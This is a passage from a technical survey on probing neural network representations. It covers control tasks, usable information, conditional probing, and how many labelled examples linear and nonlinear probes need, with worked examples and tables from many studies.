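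The choice of probe mattered more on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, which multiplies two words' vectors through a matrix of weights, was 89.0% accurate, and a probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate. The second probe also scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was slightly negative.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

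The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe performance, but some recent versions leave out the feature that makes them work. In Hewitt and Liang's design, a word keeps its random tag from training to test, so a probe can score well by memorising the tags. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a weaker check. Its probe for a language model's final answer was right 87.98% of the time, and the same kind of probe trained on random labels was right 28.24% of the time, no better than chance. The paper concludes that the first probe reads out information and does not compute the answer itself. But a probe trained on random labels can't learn anything about real answers, however powerful it is, so it would score at chance even if the first probe did compute the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct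 Answers* (2026) does use repeated labels in one of its controls. It gives all hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, so a probe that recognises positions can score well.

### Whether memorising is a fault

Pimentel and colleagues replied that asking whether the representation encodes structure or the probe has learned the task is "a false dichotomy". A probe that predicts the labels of new texts from R alone must get the information from R, whatever it learned in training.

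They also objected to the control task itself. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for such a task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, or the most common tag if the word is unknown. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is part of knowing a language, as when a child learns words.

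The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that random answers keep the representation from contributing, since a representation that makes words easy to recognise also helps a probe on the control task.

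The reply is right about mutual information, but a strong probe's success can still mislead us about what the network has done. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example. PatchTST, a forecasting network, cuts a series into patches of 16 numbers and first multiplies each patch by a matrix. For properties such as a patch's variance, probes with hidden layers already reached their best scores right after this step, because they could undo the multiplication and calculate the variance from the raw numbers. Linear probes improved only after a later layer. The strong probes showed that the information was there from the start, but the network had not yet done anything to compute the variance.

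Voita and Titov take a third position in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that succeeds by memorising takes more bits to describe, which raises the total, so the result depends less on the choice of probe family.

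### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues conceded that a representation can make information easier to extract, and called for a rigorous definition of "easier". *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides one, using a measure of information that depends on the family of probes allowed.

Let V be a family of functions. Each function f gives probabilities f[r] for the labels when it receives a representation r, and fixed probabilities f[∅] when it receives nothing. Then

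H_V(C|R) = lowest value over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](C)

H_V(C) = lowest value over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](C)

I_V(R→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|R).

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information. Strictly, "lowest value" means the infimum, which the family may approach without reaching. Xu and colleagues require that the family always have the option of ignoring the input. If a function in V outputs certain probabilities for some r, V must also contain a function that outputs those same probabilities for every r and when given no input. A logistic regression can ignore its input by setting its weights to zero. This condition ensures that usable information is never negative, and it is zero when R and C are independent.

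If V contains every function, the best member outputs the true p(c|r), and I_V(R→C) equals I(C;R). If a family U contains all of V, the minimum over U cannot be higher, so H_U(C|R) ≤ H_V(C|R). A given loss therefore becomes no harder to reach as the family widens. Usable information itself could still fall, because H_V(C) can fall too. For ordinary classification probes it doesn't, since even the smallest family can output the base rate and H_V(C) is simply H(C). Subtracting then gives

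I(C;R) − I_V(R→C) = H_V(C|R) − H(C|R),

which is the approximation error. In the exclusive-or example, a linear family has no usable information and an approximation error of 1 bit.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But the encrypted version is nearly useless to an ordinary text classifier until it is decrypted. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in which every sentence is assigned its own integer. That integer has the same mutual information with any concept as BERT's representation of the sentence, but BERT's representation is far more useful. They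 concluded that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing, and that choosing V, the set of allowed probes, means stating a hypothesis about how the network encodes the concept.

Usable information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric. For example, a reader with limited computing power can easily multiply two large primes but can't recover them from their product, because factoring is hard.

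Any limit on the size of the weights is also part of the probe family's definition. In the earlier example, a coordinate is 0 for "no" and 0.001 for "yes". A logistic regression with unlimited weights can get arbitrarily close to the full bit, but if the weight cannot exceed 1, the usable information is about 0.0004 bits. Choi and colleagues proved a related bound for balanced yes/no concepts that a flat boundary separates perfectly. If the probe's log-odds favour the true label by at least d on every text, its estimate of the mutual information is within e^−d nats of the true value, or about 0.01 bits at d = 5.

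### A better probe score without new information

Computation can create usable information, so a probe may improve when it receives an extra input that contains nothing new. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The representation is a single number, O, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The concept is present with probability 1/(1 + exp(−O²)), which is 0.731 when O is −1 or 1 and 0.5 when O is 0.

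A logistic regression on O has the score aO + b. Replacing a with −a gives the same average loss, because −1 and 1 are equally common and have the same label probabilities. Log loss is convex in the weights, so the loss at the midpoint, a = 0, is no higher than at a or −a. The best linear probe therefore uses a = 0 and predicts the overall rate of 0.654 for every input, with a loss of 0.6449 nats.

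Adding O² as a second coordinate allows the score 0 × O + 1 × O², which gives the exact probabilities and lowers the loss to 0.6192 nats. Usable information for a linear family therefore rises from zero to 0.0257 nats, or 0.037 bits. The mutual information stays at 0.037 bits, because O already determined O². If the first probe had a second input that was always zero, both probes would have the same number of parameters, but the result wouldn't change.

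Liang and colleagues then looked for false gains in real probes, using vision transformers that produce routing signals, such as the weights used to select among a network's components. Researchers had found that adding these signals to the network's outputs helped probes predict whether its answer was correct. Liang and colleagues replaced the correctness labels with random ones whose probability depended only on the network's confidence, so the routing signals could add nothing. A neural-network probe still showed a gain from them over a probe given only confidence in 308 of 600 tests, while a less powerful logistic probe showed none. Here the probe family already contained the true formula, so a missing square could not explain the false gains, and Liang and colleagues traced them to how training selected the final weights.

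### Conditional probing

To measure what a representation adds to a simpler baseline, such as word identity, researchers usually probe each and subtract the scores. The difference can be misleading if the two carry different information about the concept. For example, a representation that encoded parts of speech only for ambiguous words would score below word identity, because most words are unambiguous, even though it would supply the information that word identity lacks.

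Hewitt and colleagues' method, conditional probing, gives the probe both. They train one probe on B joined to R and another on B joined to a vector of zeros, and subtract the second probe's performance from the first's. With log loss, the difference estimates

I_V(R→C | B) = H_V(C|B) − H_V(C|B,R).

In an experiment on ELMo with linear probes, ordinary subtraction showed that the first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the fixed word vectors, and the second layer 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So most of the second layer's apparent deficit relative to the first was in information that the word vectors already supplied, much as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. In RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors also remained accessible in deeper layers than ordinary probing suggested.

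A positive result from conditional probing doesn't show that R contains information that B lacks. In Liang and colleagues' example, conditional probing with a linear family would measure 0.037 bits in O² beyond those in O, although the conditional mutual information is zero.

### Matching the probe to the network

The definition doesn't specify which V to choose. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) proposes choosing the family that the network could apply. A probe meant to measure how much information a component of the network could extract should have the same form as that component. A classifier's last layer is usually linear, so a linear probe suits the vectors that enter it. PatchTST's forecasting head is also linear, which is why that study used linear probes.

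Pimentel and colleagues trained an attention head as the probe for the inner layers of BERT and two similar models. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that combine vectors from different words. A head uses two matrices to calculate a weight for each pair of words. The researchers started with random matrices and trained them so that the largest weights linked grammatically related words. The probability of a syntax tree was the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. V was the set of distributions that the head could produce with different values of the two matrices.

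They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. In the best layer, the probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. The 31.2-bit estimate came from a large neural network and may be too low, so the true shares may be smaller than the reported 82% to 90%. A more restricted probe, whose two matrices had to be equal, extracted only 23 bits. An untrained network yielded much less syntactic information than the trained ones.

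When BERT's own trained attention heads replaced the probe, none produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. The heads could extract the syntax, but it remained unclear whether they do, because several heads might each extract part of it.

### When a limited reader gets nothing

A representation can store information about a concept even when a limited reader can use none of it. Wu (2026) proved this in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* for readers that can look at only k one-bit memory cells.

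The construction spreads each stored bit X, a fair coin flip, over a block of k + 1 cells. It fills k of the cells with independent coin flips and sets the last so that the number of ones in the block is odd if X is 1 and even if X is 0. For example, if k = 2, X = 1 and the flips are 1 and 0, the last cell must be 0 because the flips already contain an odd number of ones.

Any k cells of the block look like independent coin flips whatever X is, because the remaining cell determines whether the count is odd or even. A reader limited to k cells is therefore wrong half the time, even if it chooses each cell after seeing the previous ones, while a reader of all k + 1 cells is always right. The whole memory keeps every stored bit, and an invertible recoding makes each bit recoverable with a single read. Wu shows that the information available through k reads is a case of V-information, where V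 is the set of all readers limited to k reads.

Wu warns against equating cells with neurons, but an ordinary linear probe also fails on the same encoding, even though it reads every coordinate. If each cell is written as 1 or −1, any product of k or fewer cells is uncorrelated with X. The slope of the log loss at zero weights depends only on these correlations, so it is zero, and because the loss is convex, zero weights are best. A polynomial probe of degree k therefore cannot get its loss below 1 bit, although the product of all k + 1 cells gives X. With k = 1, X is the exclusive-or of two cells.

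The theorem applies more directly to probes that read few inputs. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes probes on sparse autoencoder features that use only the features whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. In Wu's encoding, every cell has the same average in both classes, so all the differences would be zero and this rule could not rank the cells.

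### Counting parameters

A family's size in parameters gives a rough idea of what fitting it will demand. For a yes/no concept and vectors of 4,096 coordinates, the counts are:

| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4,097 |
| Attention probe with one head | 8,192 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 40,981 |
| Low-rank polynomial of degree 5 | about 1.05 million |
| Hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units | about 1.07 million |
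| Full quadratic | about 8.4 million |

The attention probe scores a text using the vectors of all its tokens. One set of 4,096 weights determines how much each token counts, and another determines each token's score. The network with three hidden layers has the same architecture as the one *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) used to detect false statements.

The full quadratic probe has a weight for each of 8,386,560 products of two different coordinates, 4,096 squares and 4,096 single coordinates, plus a constant. A full polynomial of degree 5 would need about 10¹⁶ weights. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid this by writing the quadratic part as

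λ₁(u₁·r)² + λ₂(u₂·r)² + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·r)²,

where each u is a vector of learned weights and each λ a learned number. Higher degrees use higher powers in the same way, so each costs about 262,000 parameters. The price is that the probe can no longer give every product its own weight.

A probe's parameter count is a poor measure of what it can express. An attention probe has only twice as many weights as a logistic regression on the average token vector, but it can pick out one revealing token among hundreds, which the logistic regression cannot do. Depth is also a poor measure, because a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it is wide enough.

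### What extra power has gained in practice

Oldfield and colleagues compared probes for harmful prompts, using a dataset with 86,800 training prompts. The scores are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, out of 100:

| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Neural network | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
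| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The best nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.04 to 1.54 points. For some categories of harmful prompt, the polynomial probe improved accuracy by as much as 10%.

The gain is much larger when the concept depends on combinations of features. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) probed the vision model DINOv2 for which pairings of colour and shape, such as a red square, were present in an image. The labels had 39.9 bits of entropy. Linear probes extracted 5.7 bits from the model's single summary vector, quadratic probes 17.9 and deep networks 19.4, so most of the improvement came from products of two coordinates. The quadratic probes had 64 times as many parameters as the linear ones, and the deep networks nearly 3,000 times as many. An attention probe extracted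 36.8 bits, but it used the vectors for individual patches of the image, so its score doesn't show that the summary vector contains more than 19.4 bits.

A similar caution applies to *Reasoning Theater*, where an attention probe reached 87.98% and a linear probe reached 31.85%. An attention probe can give some tokens more weight than others, so the gap need not come from a nonlinear encoding within any one vector.

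In other studies, making the probe more powerful helped only slightly or made it worse. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that adding a hidden layer raised accuracy from 0.961 to 0.969 where a linear probe already worked, but lowered it from 0.560 to 0.525 where the linear probe was failing. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), a neural probe did worse than a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons on a dataset with 565 examples. On a dataset for a different task, with 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12 comparisons, but by at most 0.032 in F1.

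*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) shows how a stronger probe's gain can come from what the probe itself computes. The paper probed CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for spatial relations described in the caption. In an early layer, a neural-network probe scored up to 0.214, about the same as the 0.218 it scored on a list of the caption's words. By the last layer, its advantage over a linear probe had nearly disappeared (0.086 against 0.066). On the word list, a linear probe scored 0.359, well above the neural network.

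### Choosing by purpose

To detect whether information is present at all, the researcher should try several families of probe and keep the one with the lowest loss on new texts. Selectivity doesn't matter here, because if a probe can predict the labels of new texts from R, then R contains the information, even if most of the computation happens in the probe. The test is most worthwhile when R may have lost information, for example through pooling or compression. If the text determines the label and R determines the text, then R also determines the label, and no test is needed.

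To show that a concept is accessible, a researcher should choose the probe family before looking at the results and use it for every layer and model she compares. The network's next component is a good guide to which family to choose. She can report the result as usable information for that family, and use conditional probing to exclude what the words alone reveal. If the probe had enough examples and trained properly, low usable information for linear probes is then a finding about the representation, even when I(C;R) is at its maximum.

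Someone building a working detector can use whichever probe performs best on realistic new data without needing too much compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that pass every token's vector through a small neural network and then combine the tokens with several attention heads. Oldfield and colleagues reduce computation by evaluating their polynomial probe one degree at a time. The linear part runs first, and the calculation stops there if the probability is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, it continues to the higher degrees. On Gemma 3 27B, this often matched the full polynomial's performance while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

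## Finding out whether there are enough labelled examples

A linear probe can fail even on a concept that the network encodes linearly. The best possible linear probe may be nearly perfect, but one fitted to a few hundred examples can still be poor because so few examples leave its weights uncertain. This estimation error shrinks as the researcher adds labelled examples.

### A linear concept in 4,096 dimensions

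Suppose a balanced yes/no concept moves the representation along a single direction. "Yes" texts have the average vector m + μ and "no" texts have m − μ, where μ has length δ = 2. Each of the d = 4,096 coordinates varies independently around its class average, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Each class average is therefore two standard deviations from the midpoint m.

The ideal classifier projects a vector r onto μ and checks which side of the midpoint m it falls on. Its accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The mutual information I(C;R) is about 0.91 bits. The true log-odds are 2μ·(r − m), which is linear in r, so logistic regression has no approximation error here.

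The researcher doesn't know μ and has to estimate it. A difference-of-means probe subtracts the average "no" vector from the average "yes" vector and uses half the result, w, as its direction. With n examples, half in each class, every coordinate of w is off by a random error with variance 1/n. That is tiny for one coordinate, but 4,096 of them add up, and the squared length of w is about δ² + d/n. Along w, each class mean is about δ²/|w| from the midpoint and the noise still has a standard deviation of 1, so

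accuracy ≈ Φ(δ² / √(δ² + d/n)).

| Labelled examples | Accuracy | Information in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 0.22 bits |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.72 bits |
| 10,000 | 97% | 0.89 bits |
| Unlimited | 97.7% | 0.91 bits |

With 100 examples, the random part of w has a length of 6.4, more than three times the length of μ. The probe only computes averages, so there is no optimisation error and all the accuracy it loses is due to estimation error.

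The number of dimensions affects accuracy only through the ratio d/n. If 40 coordinates varied instead of 4,096, a hundred examples would give 97% accuracy. Stronger separation also helps. With δ = 4 and all 4,096 coordinates varying, a hundred examples give 98%. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the formula shows how a probe can fail but can't predict its accuracy on a particular model.

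### Why a perfect training score proves nothing

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide n points in d dimensions. If the points have no special alignment, the share of all possible yes/no labellings that some boundary fits perfectly is

[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. This equals the probability that n − 1 fair coin flips include at most d heads.

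With 4,096 dimensions, the share is 100% for up to 4,097 points, still about 98% at 8,000, exactly half at 8,194 and about 1% at 8,400. The 100% figure holds because requiring a linear score to equal +1 or −1 at each point gives one equation per point, and 4,096 weights and a constant are enough unknowns to solve up to 4,097 equations.

If a researcher labelled 2,000 texts by flipping coins, some linear probe would still classify every one correctly, but it would be right only about half the time on new texts. A linear probe would also fit random labels on the 1,400 training passages per concept in Agarwal's benchmark, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, whose representations have 4,096 coordinates, more than the number of passages.

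Perfect separation also causes problems for log loss. When a boundary separates the training examples, multiplying all the weights by a constant above 1 always lowers the training loss, so a logistic regression without a penalty has no finite best fit. Its predicted probabilities move towards 0 and 1, and its mistakes on new texts add much more to the log loss.

### A richer representation with a worse probe

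Estimation error can be large enough to reverse a comparison that theory has already settled. In theory, multilingual BERT's vectors carry at least as much part-of-speech information as fastText's, but in six of eleven languages Pimentel and colleagues recovered less from them. These are their estimates of the uncertainty remaining, in bits, ordered by the amount of training data:

| Language | Training words | With BERT | With fastText | BERT's apparent gain |
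|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
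| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

(The gains were computed before rounding.) BERT came out ahead in four of the five languages with more than 100,000 training words, but in only one of the six with fewer: Marathi, whose test set had just 412 words. The pattern fits a shortage of data, although the number of words alone doesn't explain the result for Finnish.

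The Turkish row also gives a minimum for the BERT probe's excess loss. The true uncertainty given BERT's vector is at most the true uncertainty given fastText's, which is at most 0.23 bits. The BERT probe's loss was 0.36 bits, so its excess loss was at least 0.13 bits. More generally, if a probe on something computed from a representation R has a lower loss than a probe on R itself, and the test set is large enough, then the excess loss of the probe on R is at least the difference between the two losses.

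Pimentel and colleagues also gave each word its own arbitrary code. These codes identify words just as fastText does, yet the remaining uncertainty in Turkish was 0.88 bits. FastText gives similar words similar vectors, so a probe can apply what it learned from one word to another. With arbitrary codes, the probe has to be trained on each word.

### Learning curves on large models

The most direct test for estimation error is a learning curve. The researcher trains the same probe on 100 examples, then 200, 400 and so on, and scores each version on the same held-out texts. If the last doubling still clearly improved the score, the probe needs more labelled examples.

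Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, plotted such curves for three concepts that a monitor might watch for: the situation is high-stakes, the reply is harmful to a person, and the reply follows the user's instruction. The probes read Gemma-3-27B-IT. They gave every token a linear score and took a weighted average. Language models wrote the training conversations, and the test conversations came from fourteen other datasets. These are the average AUCs with training data from one of the writers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

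| Training examples | High-stakes | Harmful | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.651 | 0.585 |
| 30 | 0.882 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| 80 | 0.913 | 0.888 | 0.724 |
| 170 | 0.934 | 0.908 | 0.801 |
| 350 | 0.926 | 0.903 | 0.899 |
| 590 | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.932 |

With 590 labelled examples, the probe for whether a reply follows instructions had the highest score of the three probes and was still improving. Someone who stopped at 80 examples might have concluded that the model barely represents this concept.

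The counts in the table exclude the labelled conversations that Checkervarty used to check each probe and decide when to stop training it. There were 290 to 1,908 of these, depending on the concept, so a researcher without such a set would need more labels than the table lists.

To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^−k),

where L is the starting level, U the level the curve is heading for, k its steepness, and m the number of examples at which half the gain has arrived. The median m was 22 for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and 164 for instruction-following. With four unknowns and only six or seven points per curve, the fits are loose, and for a third of the curves the plausible range of m spans more than a factor of ten.

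Instruction-following needed more data because its examples come in different kinds, and training on one kind helps the probe little with the others. For instance, a reply can fail by refusing for no reason or by contradicting a document the user supplied. For any single kind, about 11 synthetic examples gave half the gain, compared with 7 for the other two concepts. But a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for high-stakes situations.

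Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning. If a concept has K kinds and the average AUC across kinds is T, a mixed training set needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind does. For real instruction-following conversations, K = 6 and T = 0.59 give 5.1, and the measured multiple was 4.7. The rule was within a factor of two for twelve of the fourteen test sets with real data, and for eight of thirteen with synthetic data.

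A curve can also level off because the training examples come from a different distribution than the test examples. When the model writing the training examples received only a general description of instruction-following, one set of probes peaked at 0.778 with 80 examples and fell to 0.712 with 590. Probes trained on the test distributions reached 0.98, so the concept was readable. The earlier definition of estimation error applies when training and test examples come from the same distribution. Collecting more examples from a different one may not help.

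### Rare positives and wrong labels

The total number of labels can exaggerate how much a probe has to learn from. If the two classes have n₁ and n₂ examples, the difference-of-means formula still works with n replaced by

4 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

Ten positives and ten negatives give an effective sample size of 20. Increasing the negatives to 1,750 raises it to about 40, and adding more can't raise it above 40.

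This fits what *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* found for spam. With 1 to 10 positives, using 1,750 negatives instead of a balanced set raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made no difference, presumably because the probes were already near their plateau. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Larger models also tended to need fewer positives, though not in every comparison.

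Wrong labels also reduce the effective number of examples. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the distance between the two class averages halves, and the formula gives the same accuracy as for a quarter as many clean labels. In the Gaussian example with a thousand labels, this lowers accuracy on correctly labelled texts from 92% to 81%, the same as training on 250 clean labels.

Real datasets may be this noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. The majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of the sentences, though some of those verdicts may be mistaken. Real labelling errors are also rarely random, and errors that follow a pattern can be worse than random ones because a probe can learn the pattern.

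### Sizing a sample in advance

Learning theory offers guarantees on how far a sample can mislead. Xu and colleagues proved one for usable information, the gain that the best member of a probe family V achieves. They estimate it from N examples using the best fit to those same examples. If every log-probability the family can output lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2ε,

|true usable information − estimate| ≤ 4𝓡 + 2B √(2 ln(1/ε) / N),

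in nats. Here 𝓡 is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely its members' log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs on N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A flexible family has a large 𝓡, which allows for the kind of overfitting that Cover's count describes.

The guarantee is too weak to use for deciding how many examples to label. With N = 10,000, ε = 0.025 and the probe's probabilities clipped to between 0.01 and 0.99, B is 4.6 and the second term alone is 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits. For linear probes, a standard result is that 𝓡 is at most the largest weight vector's length times the longest representation's length, divided by √N. In the Gaussian example these lengths are about 4 and 64, so getting the first term down to 0.1 bits would take more than 200 million examples. Yet the difference-of-means probe came within 0.02 bits of the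 full information with only 10,000. The bound is so loose here because it has to hold for every distribution, including much harder ones.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use a bound of this type to plan comparisons between two probes or two networks. The researcher runs both on a small pilot dataset and halves the difference between their scores. She then solves for the number of training examples that would keep each score within that margin of the best its family can do. For accuracy and a family of |F| possible probes, the margin is

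√(2 ln(2|F|/ε) / n).

For a logistic regression on 4,096 coordinates, they calculate that a margin of 0.05 requires about 40,000 examples. That figure is too low because they count only 2³² × 4,097 possible probes. Each of the 4,097 weights can take 2³² values independently, so the number of possible probes is 2 to the power of 32 × 4,097. With the correct count, the margin requires about 73 million examples.

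Even with the smaller count, the recommendations were unstable, because the required n grows with the inverse square of the difference measured in the pilot. For one comparison between BERT and an older set of word vectors, the recommended n ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million, depending on the size of the pilot.

Their experiments on test sets are more useful. They repeatedly drew test sets of a given size and counted how often a standard significance test detected the difference between two probes, with a target of at least 80% of draws. For that same comparison, 1,024 test examples were too few and 4,096 were enough. A rougher check uses only the standard error of an accuracy p on M test texts, √(p(1 − p)/M). At 92% accuracy and 600 texts, it is 1.1 points, so a two-point rise in a learning curve could easily be chance. Training on several random draws of each size shows how much the choice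 of training examples adds to this variation.

### Measures that charge for data

A single accuracy figure says nothing about how many examples the probe needed. The online code in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, a way of counting the bits needed to transmit the labels, combines the whole learning curve into one number. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and the receiver, who both have the representations, then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. After the first block, each label costs as many bits as the probe's log loss on it, so

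code length = t₁ log₂ K + the sum of the probe's log losses on each new block.

The Gaussian example shows what this measures. Compare the 4,096-dimensional representation with one that has only 40 coordinates and the same δ. Both carry 0.91 bits about the concept. The costs below, in bits per label, are for sending 1,600 labels with recalibrated difference-of-means probes:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | 4,096 dimensions | 40 dimensions |
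|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Total | | about 755 bits | about 239 bits |

Someone who knew the true probabilities would need 139 bits in either case. The remaining bits, including those in the first block, come from having to learn the probabilities from the labels, and there are about six times as many of them in 4,096 dimensions.

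On real representations, code length can distinguish tasks on which a probe has similar accuracy. For the lowest layer of ELMo, a neural probe was 93.7% accurate on parts of speech and 96.3% accurate on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word has a random tag. But sending the labels took 173,000 bits for parts of speech and 302,000 bits for the control task. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by code length did not.

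A long code doesn't show why a probe failed, because a probe from too weak a family also needs extra bits to encode every label. But if the losses on successive blocks are still falling at the end, as in the 4,096-dimensional column, more data would help.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, object that code length grows without limit as the dataset grows, so it has no natural value to converge to. Their alternative, Bayesian mutual information, is the gain over the base rate after a learner has seen a particular dataset D of N examples:

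I_θ(R→C | D) = H_θ(C | D) − H_θ(C | R, D).

Each H_θ here is a cross-entropy, measured on the true distribution. The learner starts with a prior over its parameters θ, updates it on D, and predicts new labels with and without R. Under regularity conditions, as N grows, the quantity approaches I(C;R) if some value of θ gives the true distribution, and otherwise approaches the usable information of the learner's family.

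Unlike either limit, the information can be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell give an example in which R and C are independent, but the learner initially expects them to match. With two equally likely values, the learner gives a match a probability of 2/3. Its average loss is 1.085 bits when it uses R and 1 bit when it ignores R, so the information is −0.085 bits.

In the experiments, probes had to label the grammatical relation between pairs of words in four languages. In English, with little training data, BERT and two related models gave negative information while fastText gave positive information. With more data, the order reversed. The curves for this task were still rising when the probes had used all the training data, so even the final figures understate what the vectors contain. The curves for part-of-speech labelling had nearly levelled off in English, Basque and Turkish.

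### Trading one error for another

When more labels are too expensive, the researcher can make the probe easier to fit. The usual method adds a penalty to the training loss equal to a constant times the squared length of the weight vector. Pimentel and Cotterell note that this is equivalent to a Gaussian prior that gives small weights higher probability. A stronger penalty makes the fit depend less on chance features of the sample, which lowers estimation error, but it also rules out probes that need large weights, which raises approximation error.

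With balanced classes and a very strong penalty, the weights of a logistic regression are very small and point along the difference between the class means. The loss is nearly linear in weights this small, and it falls fastest in that direction. The small weights also keep the predicted probabilities close to 0.5, so the probabilities need recalibrating.

One version of the difference-of-means probe corrects for unequal noise by estimating how the coordinates vary together and giving less weight to noisy directions. This takes more data. When n is larger than d, making this estimate from the same examples multiplies the quantity inside Φ by about √(1 − d/n). In the Gaussian example with 5,000 labels, the correction lowers accuracy from 97% to 78%, and it has no benefit because all directions are equally noisy. Real activations are noisier in some directions than in others, so the uncorrected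 version may be the worse choice once there are enough labels.

The other common remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions. Suppose the researcher keeps 64 principal components, and these retain half of the squared distance δ² between each class mean and the midpoint. The best possible accuracy drops from 97.7% to 92.1%, but the probe has far fewer weights to estimate:

| Labelled examples | All 4,096 dimensions | 64 components |
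|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 92% |

Reducing the number of dimensions helps a probe trained on 100 labels even if it discards half of the signal, but with 10,000 labels the same loss is a mistake. Principal components don't depend on labels, so a researcher can compute them from a large collection of unlabelled texts. However, they keep the directions with the most variation, which may reflect topic or length and leave out the concept altogether.

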